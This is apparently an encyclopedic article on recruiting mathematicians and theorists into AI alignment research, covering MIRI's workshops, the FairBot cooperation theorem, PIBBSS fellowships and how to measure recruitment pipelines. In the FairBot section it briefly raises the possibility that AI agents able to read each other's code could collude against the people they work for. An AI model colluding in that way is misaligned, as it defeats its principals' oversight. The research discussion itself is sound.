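# Recruiting mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists into alignment theory

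## What alignment theory is and what recruiting theorists involves

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that pursue the goals their designers and users intend. Alignment theory is the part of the field where researchers use definitions, theorems and models to work out when a system will do this. The work is closer to mathematics or theoretical computer science than to engineering, and few people do it. Since the early 2010s, organisations have tried to recruit theorists, meaning people trained in mathematics, theoretical computer science or theoretical physics, most of whom had never worked on AI.

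### The alignment problem

Engineers train a modern AI system by choosing a numerical score, rather than writing out the system's behaviour rule by rule. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the system's parameters, sometimes trillions of them, until the score is good.

The score itself can be wrong. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), an invitation to working mathematicians, gives the example of a content recommender that should benefit its users. If nobody defines "benefit" and the company measures success by time spent on the platform, material that leaves users angry or addicted can score very well.

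Even a sensible score may not determine which goal an agent learns. Levine also describes an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, in which an agent learned to play a video game where the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent had learned to move right instead of learning to reach the coin. Both goals earned the same score during training, so the difference showed only when the coin was placed elsewhere. The agent then played as skilfully as before but went to the wrong place.

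This is harmless in a video game, but the worry is about systems with much more power to act. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, argues that newer models are better aligned by several measures, but that the improvement has not kept pace with the higher stakes that come with their capabilities. The post offers its author's intuitions rather than measurements.

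### Why some researchers think part of it is mathematical

Testing is the usual remedy for unreliable software, but an agent that has learned "move right" passes if the test levels look like the training levels. *Mathematics for Safe AI*, a programme document from the British government research funder ARIA, argues more generally that testing will not be reliable enough to certify advanced systems, because they may anticipate and exploit situations beyond human experience. It calls mathematical proof a neglected alternative. ARIA built a funding programme on this view, which is a belief rather than a finding.

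People talk about an AI system's "goals" and "beliefs", but nobody has defined either one precisely enough to measure it. Levine describes two results that show how theorems can help with this problem.

Richens and Everitt considered an agent that keeps choosing well while an experimenter changes how its environment works. A thermostat is not such an agent, because if its output were connected to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it would cool the room when it should warm it. They proved that, under certain regularity conditions, an observer who knows what the agent is trying to maximise can reconstruct an approximate causal model of the relevant environment from the agent's choices alone. The reconstruction becomes more accurate as the agent's choices improve.

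The condition that the observer already knows the goal matters a great deal. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that without further assumptions nobody can recover both the goal and the world-model from behaviour, because many different pairings of the two produce the same behaviour. Watching an AI system for longer is therefore not enough to discover its goals.

Levine claims only that preventing harm from AI is "in part" a mathematical problem, and leaves what AI ought to do, and who decides, to philosophy and politics. A participant in the forum discussion *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* recalls a stronger view from about 2012–2014, when people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that pioneered this kind of work, commonly described alignment as more of a mathematics problem than a programming problem. According to *A Defense of Work on Mathematical AI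 Safety* (Davidmanheim 2023), AI safety was then nearly synonymous with mathematical study of hypothetical agents, until the success of machine learning led many in the field to set mathematics aside. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the mathematical approach, came to think that too little time remained for it to matter much, a conclusion Davidmanheim calls premature.

One objection is lack of time. A commenter in the forum discussion also objects that many of the problems are either ill-defined or too hard, and a working mathematician there agrees. For example, computer programs vary so much that little can be proved about all of them. Progress requires a formal version of the problem that is both tractable and relevant to real AI systems. Much of the disagreement about alignment theory is about whether such versions exist.

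### The lines of theory, and how many people work on each

Agent foundations is the attempt to define agents, goals and beliefs mathematically. It draws on logic, probability, and game and decision theory. The name often also covers two neighbouring topics, "tiling agents" (whether a system that modifies itself can keep its goals) and "natural abstractions" (whether different minds must arrive at concepts that translate into one another).

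The learning-theoretic agenda is Vanessa Kosoy's programme to formalise intelligence and value alignment. It uses learning theory, which provides guarantees on how well a learner can do with limited data, and algorithmic information theory, which measures an object's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it.

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe built on algebraic geometry, describes how statistical models learn when their parameters are degenerate, for instance because many parameter settings compute the same function. Neural networks have this property. For alignment, the question is the same as in the coin game, namely which solution training finds among all those that fit the data. Suppose a model has d parameters, and consider the settings whose error is within ε of the best possible. As ε shrinks, the volume of that set shrinks roughly like ε^λ, where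 λ is called the learning coefficient. It equals d/2 for a textbook model and is often smaller for a degenerate one. Under idealised Bayesian learning, the solutions with the smallest λ gain most of the weight as data accumulate. Levine considers it an open question whether gradient descent, the method engineers use in practice, has the same preference.

Scalable oversight covers ways for people or weaker AI systems to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Complexity theorists have long studied a similar situation, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful and possibly dishonest prover. In the best-known proposal, debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge, and researchers hope that true claims are easier to defend than false ones. Theorists try to prove that such a procedure would work in the limit, given enough good human data, training time and network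 capacity.

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) want a formal account of what it means to explain a neural network's behaviour, so that they can predict when an unfamiliar input will cause extreme behaviour. They are currently looking for a method that estimates properties of a network's outputs at least as accurately as running the network on random samples. This work requires probability and complexity theory.

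Two reports from 2025 roughly estimated the size of these groups in full-time equivalents (FTEs). Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* grouped its estimates by research agenda, and *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* grouped them by organisation.

| Line of theory | Arb Research, year to 30 November 2025 | *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* |
|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | No figure for the main entry; tiling agents 1–10, natural abstractions 1–10 | Dovetail 5, Orthogonal 1; MIRI's 10 listed as closed in 2024 |
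| Learning-theoretic agenda | 3 | CORAL (Kosoy's group) 2 |
| Singular learning theory | 10–50, under a broader heading on how networks develop in training | Timaeus 8 |
| Complexity theory for scalable oversight | 5–10 | No separate figure |
| Explaining neural networks (ARC) | 1–10 | ARC 4 |

These numbers are rough. Arb Research spent about two hours on each entry, used only public information, and gives no rule for how it counted people. One reader pointed out that the entry on their own group listed three works under titles that did not exist. For the other count, the analyst looked at team pages, LinkedIn and published work, then made what they call an intuitive guess. A commenter noticed that the analyst keeps revising the guesses for past years upward, and inferred that the current total may be too low by 50 to 100 percent.

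Still, both counts show that the groups are tiny. The five active organisations in the right-hand column have 20 FTEs in total, out of about 600 in technical AI safety. The 20 excludes university theorists and people working alone. The eight entries with figures in Arb Research's theory section add up to between 14 and 73 people, some of them probably counted twice. Both sources estimate that the wider field grows by about 20 percent a year. Neither shows whether theory has grown at that rate, and both counts end before the 2026 programmes.

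### The pipeline

A pipeline is the series of steps from first hearing of a field to getting and keeping a paid research job in it.

Mathematicians first have to hear of the field in a form they take seriously. The mathematician who opened the forum discussion reported that senior colleagues were leaving for AI companies without having thought about the risk of catastrophe "for five minutes". Personal conversations had persuaded about 20 acquaintances to take the risk seriously, but the mathematician doubted that this would work without existing trust. Those who were persuaded then asked what they should do, and the mathematician had no good answer.

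A newcomer next has to learn the vocabulary of machine learning and find out which problems are open and worth solving. The second task is harder than it sounds. A participant who remembered MIRI's early efforts was no longer sure which of its problems were still open and still mattered, and asked former and current researchers for an account. Some people will give up at this point. Others will settle on mathematics that they enjoy but that has lost its connection to AI, which is harder to notice than giving up.

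The third step is a first mentored project, often through a fellowship. In the larger mentorship programmes, a stream is the group of fellows who work under one mentor or on one agenda. The number of researchers becomes a limit at this step. If an agenda has three full-time researchers, they can't supervise many beginners, and every hour of supervision is taken from their research. A few months is a short time in mathematics, so a project may end with no result, or with one that nobody takes further.

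The newcomer then needs a paid post, and may be ready for one before any exists. The organisations in the table are too small to hire every year. The alternatives are a grant, which is usually temporary, or a university job, where colleagues have to accept alignment theory as proper research.

The last step is keeping theorists in the field. Some leave because their funding runs out, the leaders of their research agenda lose confidence in it, or an AI company makes them a better offer. Others conclude, perhaps rightly, that experiments on current models are a better use of their time.

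Losses at these steps multiply. If half the people get through each of the four transitions after hearing of the field, about 6 percent of those who heard of it stay. The steps also constrain one another. If the number of posts is fixed, doubling the number of people who take a course adds very few theorists, though it may raise the quality of those who get the posts.

### How to judge a pipeline

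Applications, attendance and satisfaction scores are easy to collect, but they measure the early steps of recruitment. The simplest measure of the later steps is retention. A lasting researcher is someone still doing alignment research at least two years after entering through a programme. By then most fellowships and first grants have ended, so someone has had to decide to keep funding the researcher. The retention rate depends on whether it is calculated from everyone admitted, everyone who finished or everyone who answered a survey, and people who have left the field are probably less likely to answer.

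A recruit can stay in alignment research but leave theory, as when a topologist starts running experiments on language models. That outcome should please someone who funds alignment research in general, but someone who wants more theorems has lost a theorist. If a programme reports only a combined retention figure, readers can't tell how many recruits still work on theory.

A programme's counterfactual effect, the difference it made compared with what participants would have done without it, is the hardest thing to measure. The most committed applicants are the easiest to retain, but they are also the most likely to have entered the field without the programme. Organisers can ask participants what they would have done otherwise, but people are bad at knowing this and may overstate the programme's effect to be polite. Following up applicants who were narrowly rejected gives better evidence,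 though some of them will have joined a similar programme elsewhere, so the comparison understates how much programmes of this kind are needed.

An invented example shows how the measures fit together. A programme costs $600,000 in total and admits 20 theorists. Ten go on to a second project. After two years 3 are still doing alignment research, and 1 of those 3 would have come anyway. The cost is $30,000 per person admitted and $200,000 per lasting researcher. The cost per additional researcher is

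total cost ÷ (lasting researchers − those who would have come anyway) = $600,000 ÷ (3 − 1) = $300,000.

If one of the two additional researchers has meanwhile moved to empirical work, the programme has paid $600,000 for one additional theorist.

The cost per additional researcher can change by a factor of three depending on a judgement about one or two people's alternative careers. It would be $600,000 if the organisers had judged that two of the three would have come anyway, and $200,000 if they had judged that none would. The result also depends on chance. With 3 successes out of 20, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the underlying retention rate runs from about 3 to 38 percent, and a second cohort of the same quality could easily produce one lasting researcher, or six. This is a reason to distrust rankings of programmes based on a single cohort, but if a programme retains nobody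 from several cohorts in a row, that is evidence of a low retention rate.

None of this can be applied yet to programmes that began in 2026, because their first participants will not reach the two-year mark until 2028. Until then, the available figures are for applications, completions and second projects. In the invented example, the figure at that stage was 10 out of 20.

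## MIRI's workshops and summer programmes for mathematicians

MIRI made the earliest sustained attempt to bring mathematicians into alignment theory. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000, and it first aimed to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. According to MIRI (2024), the founders assumed that a more intelligent system would also be more moral. Yudkowsky came to think this was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. From about 2006 to 2012, its staff mostly built communities of people who took the risks of advanced AI seriously, many of whom met on the web forum LessWrong. Mathematical research became MIRI's main work in 2013, a few months after its first workshop.

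### Workshops, agendas and summer schools

MIRI's own list, *Research Workshops*, covers 27 events from November 2012 to July 2018. Four people attended the first, in Berkeley: Yudkowsky, the Google engineers Mihály Bárász and Marcello Herreshoff, and Paul Christiano, then a graduate student in computer science. The next six, up to May 2014, had 8 to 13 participants each. Most lasted about a week, but the April 2013 workshop lasted three.

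Participants spent these weeks doing research. In July 2013, for example, eight participants studied logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved. They found that a method can learn to assign high probability to every true statement of the form "all numbers have this property" and still end up assigning probability zero to some true statements of a more complicated form ("for every number there is another one such that..."). After the December 2013 workshop, participants wrote up their progress in seven short papers, which MIRI announced in *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013).

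Nate Soares attended the December workshop, his first, while still working for Google, and MIRI offered him a job soon afterwards. By his own account in MIRI's *Grants and fundraisers*, he wrote a dozen papers over the following year, half of them as main author, and became head of MIRI in 2015. Six of the papers went into MIRI's technical agenda, a collection that set out open problems and the reasons for working on them. MIRI had the agenda ready for a January 2015 conference on AI risk in Puerto Rico.

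Once MIRI had published its agenda, newcomers could read about the problems before they met anyone. In the summer of 2015 MIRI ran six three-day introductory workshops on the agenda's topics. Three were about decision theory, two were about logical uncertainty, and one was about "Vingean reflection", or how an agent can have good reason to trust a successor more intelligent than itself. Four MIRI staff worked with five to seven outsiders at each workshop. MIRI added a second agenda in 2016, on machine learning, and held four more workshops for people from that field.

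MIRI also encouraged mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers to hold their own local workshops under the name MIRIx. These could be very small. *MIRIxUW workshop report* (Eisenstat, 2015) describes one at Waterloo where four people discussed three texts on decision theory and logical uncertainty.

The MIRI Summer Fellows Program was longer and involved more teaching. MIRI ran it each year from 2015 to 2019 with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches techniques for reasoning and making decisions. The 14 participants in 2016 ranged from undergraduates to assistant professors and startup founders. According to MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016), they spent four days on CFAR's material, two on a course in MIRI's research, three on joint research, and three on forecasting practice, conversations with researchers and plans for later work. The 2018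 announcement, *AI Summer Fellows Program*, offered a free programme for 20 to 24 participants. The 2019 announcement, *MIRI Summer Fellows Program applications open*, addressed mathematicians first, then computer scientists and programmers.

By then CFAR staff had also started AI Risk for Computer Scientists, partly to find people who might work on MIRI's projects. An organiser who posted as colm told an applicant that these workshops lasted five days, took place about every two months and included more computer science and less mathematics.

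| Format | Period | Length | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| First seven research workshops | November 2012 – May 2014 | About a week; one of three weeks | 4–13 |
| Introductory workshops (six) | May – August 2015 | 3 days | 9–11, including 4 MIRI staff |
| Machine-learning workshops (four) | August 2016 – April 2017 | 2–3 days | 8–17 |
| Summer Fellows Program | 2015–2019 | 2–3 weeks | 14 in 2016; 20–24 planned in 2018 |
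| AI Risk for Computer Scientists | From about 2018 | 5 days | No figure |

How MIRI chose participants is only partly clear. Its list of workshops includes names and affiliations but no selection criteria. By 2016 anyone interested in a workshop could apply through a general form, and organisers interviewed applicants for the summer programmes. CFAR staff also looked for promising people at their ordinary courses.

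### The FairBot theorem

The best-known result from this period, which concerns the Prisoner's Dilemma, shows the kind of work a mathematician would have found at a workshop. In this game, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a version in which the players are computer programs that can read each other's source code before choosing.

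Game theorists already knew of one program that cooperates in this setting, CliqueBot, which cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. It is unexploitable, meaning it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. But two CliqueBots written in different programming languages will defect against each other, although they do the same thing. A program could instead run the opponent's code to see what it does. If both programs try this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither finishes.

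FairBot searches for a proof that the opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if such a proof exists and defects otherwise. The proofs are in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. These axioms can express facts about programs and proofs because any text can be encoded as a number.

What happens when FairBot plays another FairBot? Each one cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so the argument seems to go round in a circle, with mutual defection apparently as consistent as mutual cooperation. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 settles the matter. Write □φ for the statement "φ has a proof in Peano arithmetic". Löb's theorem is:

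If Peano arithmetic proves □φ → φ, then Peano arithmetic proves φ.

Peano arithmetic can prove the harmless-looking condition □φ → φ ("if φ has a proof, then φ is true") only when it can already prove φ. The proof uses Gödel's method of writing sentences that refer to themselves. Let ψ be the sentence "if ψ has a proof, then φ". If ψ had a proof, there would also be a proof that ψ has a proof, and the two together would give a proof of φ. This reasoning can be carried out in Peano arithmetic, which by assumption also proves □φ → φ. Peano arithmetic therefore proves "if ψ has a proof, then φ", which is ψ. Since ψ now has a proof, Peano arithmetic can also prove that ψ has a proof, and φ follows.

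Now let A be "the first FairBot cooperates" and B be "the second FairBot cooperates".

1. From the programs' code, □B → A and □A → B. Each cooperates if there is a proof that the other does.
2. So if A and B both have proofs, both are true: (□A and □B) → (A and B).
3. A proof of "A and B" contains a proof of each part, so □(A and B) → (□A and □B).
4. Putting these together, □(A and B) → (A and B).
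5. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves "A and B". Both programs find the proof, and both cooperate.

Two FairBots cooperate because FairBot needs a proof to cooperate and defects by default. If the rule were reversed, so that a program cooperated unless it found a proof that its opponent would defect, the same five steps would lead two copies to defect. The two programs don't need to have the same code, so FairBots written in different languages still cooperate. FairBot also cannot be exploited, provided that Peano arithmetic proves nothing false.

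FairBot cooperates even with a program that cooperates with everyone, and so gives up what it could gain by defecting. PrudentBot, the paper's improved program, also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. For this second test it uses a slightly stronger system, Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Proving that FairBot defects against an unconditional defector requires showing that Peano arithmetic has no proof that the defector cooperates. This depends on the consistency of Peano arithmetic, which Peano arithmetic cannot itself prove, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, and defects against the unconditional cooperator.

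A logician can follow all of this without knowing any machine learning. Barasz and colleagues also described a class of "modal agents", whose behaviour is defined by a formula in provability logic, the logic of the symbol □. Logicians had worked out the theory of that logic decades earlier, including a method for finding which statements of this circular kind are true, but applying it to a question about agents was new.

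Löb's theorem mattered to MIRI for another reason. Suppose an AI system is about to build a successor that reasons in the same formal system, and will let the successor take any action it proves safe. To justify this, the first system would ideally prove that whatever the successor proves is true, that is, □φ → φ for every φ. By Löb's theorem, it can do so only if it can prove everything, including falsehoods. MIRI's researchers named this the Löbian obstacle, and several of the first workshops were about ways around it.

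The result is far from applying to real AI systems. FairBot searches through proofs of any length, which no computer can do. Andrew Critch, another workshop participant, later gave a version that stops after proofs of length k, and two copies of it cooperate once k is large enough. How large k must be is an open question that Levine now offers to mathematicians. Even the bounded version assumes that one program can prove things about another's choices, and nobody can do that for a large neural network. The result also carries a risk, since AI agents that can read one another's code might collude against the people they work for. LaVictoire, the mathematician who drafted the paper, described modal agents in MIRI's *Robust Cooperation* (2014) as a toy universe for studying decision theory.

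### How much of the paper came from the workshops

Barasz and colleagues credit the central proof to an unpublished draft by Vladimir Slepnev, a Google engineer in Zurich who was not at the April 2013 workshop. MIRI's account begins in December 2011, when Slepnev posted on LessWrong a formal model of a decision theory that another forum member had proposed. Patrick LaVictoire, a mathematics postdoc in Madison, tried to formalise a related theory the following spring and got little reaction. In July 2012, while in the San Francisco area for a CFAR course, he sought out Yudkowsky, Christiano and others, whose response in person encouraged him to continue. Slepnev found a fatal flaw in August and LaVictoire repaired it in September.

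At the April workshop LaVictoire gave the other participants a tutorial on his construction, and their changes to it led to modal agents. Bárász and Herreshoff developed a program that works out how any two modal agents will play. Near the end of the three-week workshop, Christiano came up with PrudentBot. LaVictoire posted a draft in June, and participants in later workshops kept checking it. In September Kenny Easwaran, a philosopher, found that one minor result was harder to prove than LaVictoire had thought, and LaVictoire eventually removed it. In December Benya Fallenstein, a graduate student at Bristol, found a gap and fixed it. The finished paper appeared in January 2014.

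The workshops therefore gave people who were already exchanging ideas on a forum the time together they needed to finish something. Without the April meeting, there might still have been a paper about FairBot, but it probably wouldn't have included modal agents and PrudentBot. The episode is weaker evidence that a workshop can win over a logician who has never thought about AI, because the main contributors had found the subject for themselves.

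### Who stayed and who left

MIRI's list gives each participant's affiliation at the time, so some of them can be traced for years afterwards. Eleven outsiders attended the three-week workshop in April 2013, and four of them (Fallenstein, LaVictoire, Critch and Jessica Taylor) later worked at MIRI. The six introductory workshops of 2015 brought in 40 outsiders, and three of them (Scott Garrabrant, Abram Demski and Sam Eisenstat) joined MIRI. The April group included people who were already deeply involved in MIRI's problems, so this doesn't show that three weeks work better than three days.

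Garrabrant took the shortest route, attending a workshop from UCLA in May 2015 and joining MIRI's staff by August 2016. Demski, at the University of Southern California, had already done his own work on logical uncertainty when he first attended in July 2013, and he had joined the staff by November 2017. Eisenstat wrote up the Waterloo group's meeting three months before his first MIRI workshop. The list later shows him at Twitter, UC Berkeley and Google, and then as a MIRI researcher in November 2017. For both Demski and Eisenstat, an introductory workshop was one contact among several.

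MIRI says the 2015 summer programme also led to one full-time and two part-time hires. The organisers had planned to run it only if they had at least 14 good participants, so the hires were at most about a fifth of the group. Some of them may be among the people named above.

Other participants continued to work on alignment outside MIRI. Christiano was at OpenAI by 2017, and in 2024 he became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Jan Leike attended workshops in 2013 and 2015 and later co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team until he left in 2024. Vanessa Kosoy attended one in May 2015, and her learning-theoretic agenda is now a separate line of theory. By November 2017, Taylor was working independently and Critch was at UC Berkeley.

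Counting Leike and Kosoy along with the three who joined MIRI, at least 5 of the 40 outsiders from 2015 became long-term researchers. The real number is probably higher, since the list doesn't show what people did after they stopped attending. Senior academics seldom came back. John Baez, a mathematician at UC Riverside who wrote two posts about the December 2013 workshop, appears once, and so does Easwaran.

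### Judgements of the research

In 2016 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy reviewed five results from the previous 18 months that MIRI considered among its best. It sent each of the four written results to two of its technical advisors and one or two outside academics. Most reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The exception was a paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on self-reference in proof-checking software, which its reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written. To the advisors, the results together seemed about what an intelligent graduate student might produce without supervision in one to three years. They also thought the work especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning.

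There are reasons to treat this verdict with some care. At Open Philanthropy's request, the selection favoured work by newer staff and left out older collaborations with Christiano, who was one of the advisors. MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed without much longer discussions, whether or not the work was good. The fifth result, logical induction, had no external review because MIRI had not yet written it up. It treats mathematical statements as stocks whose prices are probabilities, and requires that no trader with limited computing time and bounded risk can make unlimited profits. Soares, Taylor and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen are among its authors (MIRI 2016). Levine still presents logical induction to mathematicians as an answer to how an agent should reason about statements it has not yet proved.

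Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000. It decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more full-time researchers.

MIRI's priorities changed soon afterwards. From 2017 to 2020 it focused mainly on a new, engineering-heavy research programme. In December 2020 Soares wrote that this programme had "largely failed", a phrase sometimes misapplied to agent foundations. The agent foundations team stayed the same size in 2021 and 2022, and MIRI did not try to expand it. According to MIRI (2024), the organisation began scaling back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, and began turning towards public communication and policy in 2023. Its leaders had concluded that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and that governments would have to halt the development of smarter-than-human AI.

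The agent foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. MIRI praised the team's work but said Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic about such research producing significant results soon enough. The leadership had considered giving the team a new focus or keeping it as an independent group under MIRI's legal and financial umbrella, but decided against both. In August, Demski reported in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (abramdemski, 2024) that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not found funding. He had set up a page for small donations and was going back to research in the meantime. A forum member helping the team look for a new home expected most of them to find one, probably as individual researchers under a shared umbrella organisation, but said they had not agreed on a leader or an agenda.

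### Whether the design worked

The case for the workshops is that a few recruits were enough. Hardly anyone else was working on these problems at the time, so a handful of people could produce most of the early results. Fallenstein, Kumar, Kosoy, Garrabrant, Demski, Soares and Taylor wrote the four papers in Open Philanthropy's review, and all seven had first come to a MIRI workshop as outsiders. Garrabrant co-wrote two of the papers within a year of his first workshop. Despite its doubts about the research, Open Philanthropy credited MIRI with increasing the supply of technical people who think carefully about AI risk, and listed this among its reasons for the grant. Some of the material has also lasted, and Levine's 2026 invitation starts its mathematics with FairBot.

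Critics can accept all this and still argue that the programme recruited people into research of doubtful value. Open Philanthropy's review supports them, as does much of what MIRI's own leaders have written since 2020 about the field's progress. MIRI may also have put people off. Open Philanthropy believed the way MIRI talked about alignment had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem, or afraid of being associated with it. A list of participants can't show how many people stayed away for that reason.

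The arrangement was also fragile because MIRI wrote the agenda, ran the workshops and employed the people who did best at them. When its leaders lost confidence in the agenda, the jobs ended too. Theorists with university jobs would not have faced this risk, but they tended to attend only once.

One reader of MIRI's 2024 strategy post estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, many of them with similar basic assumptions, and argued that this was far too small a sample to show the problem was hopeless. If the estimate is roughly right, it also counts against the workshops as a way to recruit, because after a decade the field still had few people working from different starting points.

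## PIBBSS and the interdisciplinary fellowship

Since 2022, PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behaviour in Biological and Social Systems) has run a summer fellowship that pairs researchers from other sciences with mentors in alignment. It sought out people who hadn't already found MIRI's problems for themselves, whereas MIRI's workshops worked best for those who had. The organization now calls itself Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt.

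Brains, ant colonies, markets and evolving populations all produce behaviour that looks purposeful. Researchers who study how this behaviour arises may have concepts that alignment researchers lack. PIBBSS called this a bet in its retrospective on the first fellowship, and warned that natural systems might differ from AI designs in ways that make the comparison invalid.

Theorists were a minority from the start. Of the 20 fellows in 2022, about five came from philosophy, four from physics and complex systems, four from neuroscience and cognitive science, and three from biology. The other four were economists, a chemist and a computational social scientist. Mathematics had no category of its own. PIBBSS did not publish a breakdown by discipline for the next two years, but about 4 of the 18 fellows in 2023 and 3 of the 12 in 2024 had mainly mathematical projects.

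### From application to project

PIBBSS had 121 applicants in 2022. It gave about 60 of them a work task, interviewed about 40 and accepted 20, nearly all with graduate-level research experience or the equivalent. Six of the 20 had almost no previous exposure to the idea of AI risk, ten knew of it but had not encountered the technical discussion, and only four had encountered that discussion. The fellowship was therefore reaching people who were new or nearly new to alignment, which MIRI had rarely managed.

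Fellows first spent six weeks in a reading group on AI risk. An opening retreat followed, with lectures on information theory and reinforcement learning as well as alignment. Most fellows then worked for about three months on a project with an alignment researcher. In 2023 most mentors took one fellow and some took two. A few fellows worked without a mentor, if the organisers liked their idea and had good evidence that they could manage alone. The organisers thought this went well, and it eased the shortage of mentors.

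| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellows | 20 | 18 | 12 |
| Mentors | 14 | 11 | At least 9 |
| Location | Optional office in Prague | Remote, then six weeks in Prague | Three months in London |
| Retreats | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Funders named | None | None | Survival and Flourishing Fund, Long-Term Future Fund, Cooperative AI Fund, Foresight Institute |

PIBBSS has not published a total cost for any of these years. The 2022 stipend was $3,000 a month, so stipends for 20 people over three months came to about $180,000, before travel, accommodation, retreats and staff. Organising the 2023 fellowship took the equivalent of one and a half full-time jobs. In 2024 PIBBSS had to drop the closing retreat because its budget was tight, and it later regretted doing so.

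The affiliate programme, which began in January 2024, supports researchers for longer. After its first summer, PIBBSS had sketched the idea of giving six months or more of individual support to people who could already pursue their own line of research. Affiliates need to arrive with an idea, so they don't need a mentor with a ready-made problem.

### What went wrong, and what changed

PIBBSS judged that 6 to 10 of the first 20 fellows had made interesting progress, but little of it was public by the end of the summer, partly because fellows with academic careers preferred to aim for papers, which take longer than forum posts. Fellows with little research experience struggled. PIBBSS also attracted few people from law, political theory and other theoretical social sciences.

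Results also varied by subject. Projects in agent foundations, complex systems and the nature of minds made progress most consistently, though only about half of them gained momentum. Projects on the alignment of current machine-learning systems had more trouble, and those that succeeded tended to be by fellows who already knew some machine learning. PIBBSS attributed this to differences in vocabulary between fields. A decision theorist can immediately recognise a question about agents, but an evolutionary biologist who wants to say something about deep learning must first work out what, if anything, in a neural network corresponds to selection or fitness.

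Newcomers did best on the more theoretical questions, which is encouraging for anyone trying to recruit theorists. But PIBBSS and its mentors were evaluating their own projects, and they acknowledged that the safety benefits of this kind of work are mostly indirect.

The organisers of the 2023 fellowship, Nora Ammann and Dusan Nesic, asked fellows for a report at the start, middle and end of their projects, and finished with a public symposium. They also chose more experienced people, typically late-stage doctoral students or postdocs. Both thought these changes made the research considerably better. By 2024, according to PIBBSS, fellows were even more senior and engaged more with present-day AI systems. PIBBSS said the remaining problems included weak support after the fellowship and too little technical help with experiments.

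In July 2024, Ammann announced in *New Executive Team & Board* (2024) that she was leaving the directorship to join ARIA and would sit on PIBBSS's board. Nesic and Lucas Teixeira took over. PIBBSS had already begun in late 2023 to focus on a few research directions that its staff found promising, instead of backing the interdisciplinary idea in general. It has also run a research residency with Iliad, an alignment theory organisation.

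### Where the fellows went

Several fellows worked on the kinds of questions discussed at MIRI workshops. In 2023 Martín Soto looked for an algorithm for updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that seemed best before it received its information. The algorithm he found had many of the properties he wanted but lacked some important ones. Cecilia Wood studied agents that can rewrite their own goals.

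Guillaume Corlouer simulated gradient descent on models with one or two dimensions to see whether it favours the solutions that singular learning theory predicts. The predictions held when training moved from a regular region into a singular one, but seemed to fail when training got stuck in a singular region.

Yevgeny Liokumovich, an assistant professor at the University of Toronto, joined the fellowship in 2024 and worked on the same theory. He derived finer terms in the formula for free energy, the quantity that determines which solutions Bayesian learning prefers. PIBBSS thought he might not have found an agenda suited to his expertise without the fellowship. He planned to keep collaborating with researchers in the area and perhaps to supervise doctoral students in AI safety. MIRI seldom kept mathematicians who, like him, held university posts.

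Others went further from theory. Gabriel Weil, an assistant professor of law, wrote about using tort law to reduce catastrophic risk. Matthew Clarke moved from biomedical research to experiments on the internal features of language models. Agustin Martinez Suñé, who worked on safety guarantees for AI agents, received a postdoc offer. PrincInt's home page, *Connecting scientists*, quotes Jan Kirchner, now a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, and Daniel Herrmann, a 2022 fellow who is now an assistant professor of philosophy at the University of North Carolina. Herrmann credits the fellowship with showing him how to connect academic philosophy with AI safety.

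### How Simplex began

The best-known research connected with PIBBSS comes from Simplex, which Adam Shai and Paul Riechers founded in 2024. Neither founder came through the summer fellowship. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, a researcher who often wrote to strangers, brought them together. They tell the story in episode *36* (2024) of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research.

Riechers had a doctorate in computational mechanics, a branch of physics that studies the limits of prediction. Gietelink Oldenziel contacted him unexpectedly to say that computational mechanics was the answer to AI safety. Riechers thought he sounded like "a crazy person" and told him it wouldn't work because the theory is about systems that change over time, whereas information in a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, passes straight from the first layer to the last. As they kept talking,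 Riechers realized that a transformer does have a relevant kind of dynamics, because its internal state changes with every word it processes.

Shai was a neuroscientist who trained rats for experiments on perception. He had come across computational mechanics about eight years earlier but had never managed to apply it. ChatGPT upset most of his beliefs about what intelligence requires. By then he had met Gietelink Oldenziel at an event, where they discussed the theory. Shai also contacted Sarah Marzen, another specialist in computational mechanics, and eventually all four began working together.

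Recruitment programmes became involved after that. Riechers spent the beginning of 2024 in MATS, a large mentorship programme, where he learned much of the machine learning he lacked. Shai became a PIBBSS affiliate for about six months. Teixeira, then at PIBBSS, co-authored the group's first paper. PIBBSS also helped run a hackathon on the research, where eight small teams worked on problems that Shai and Riechers had outlined.

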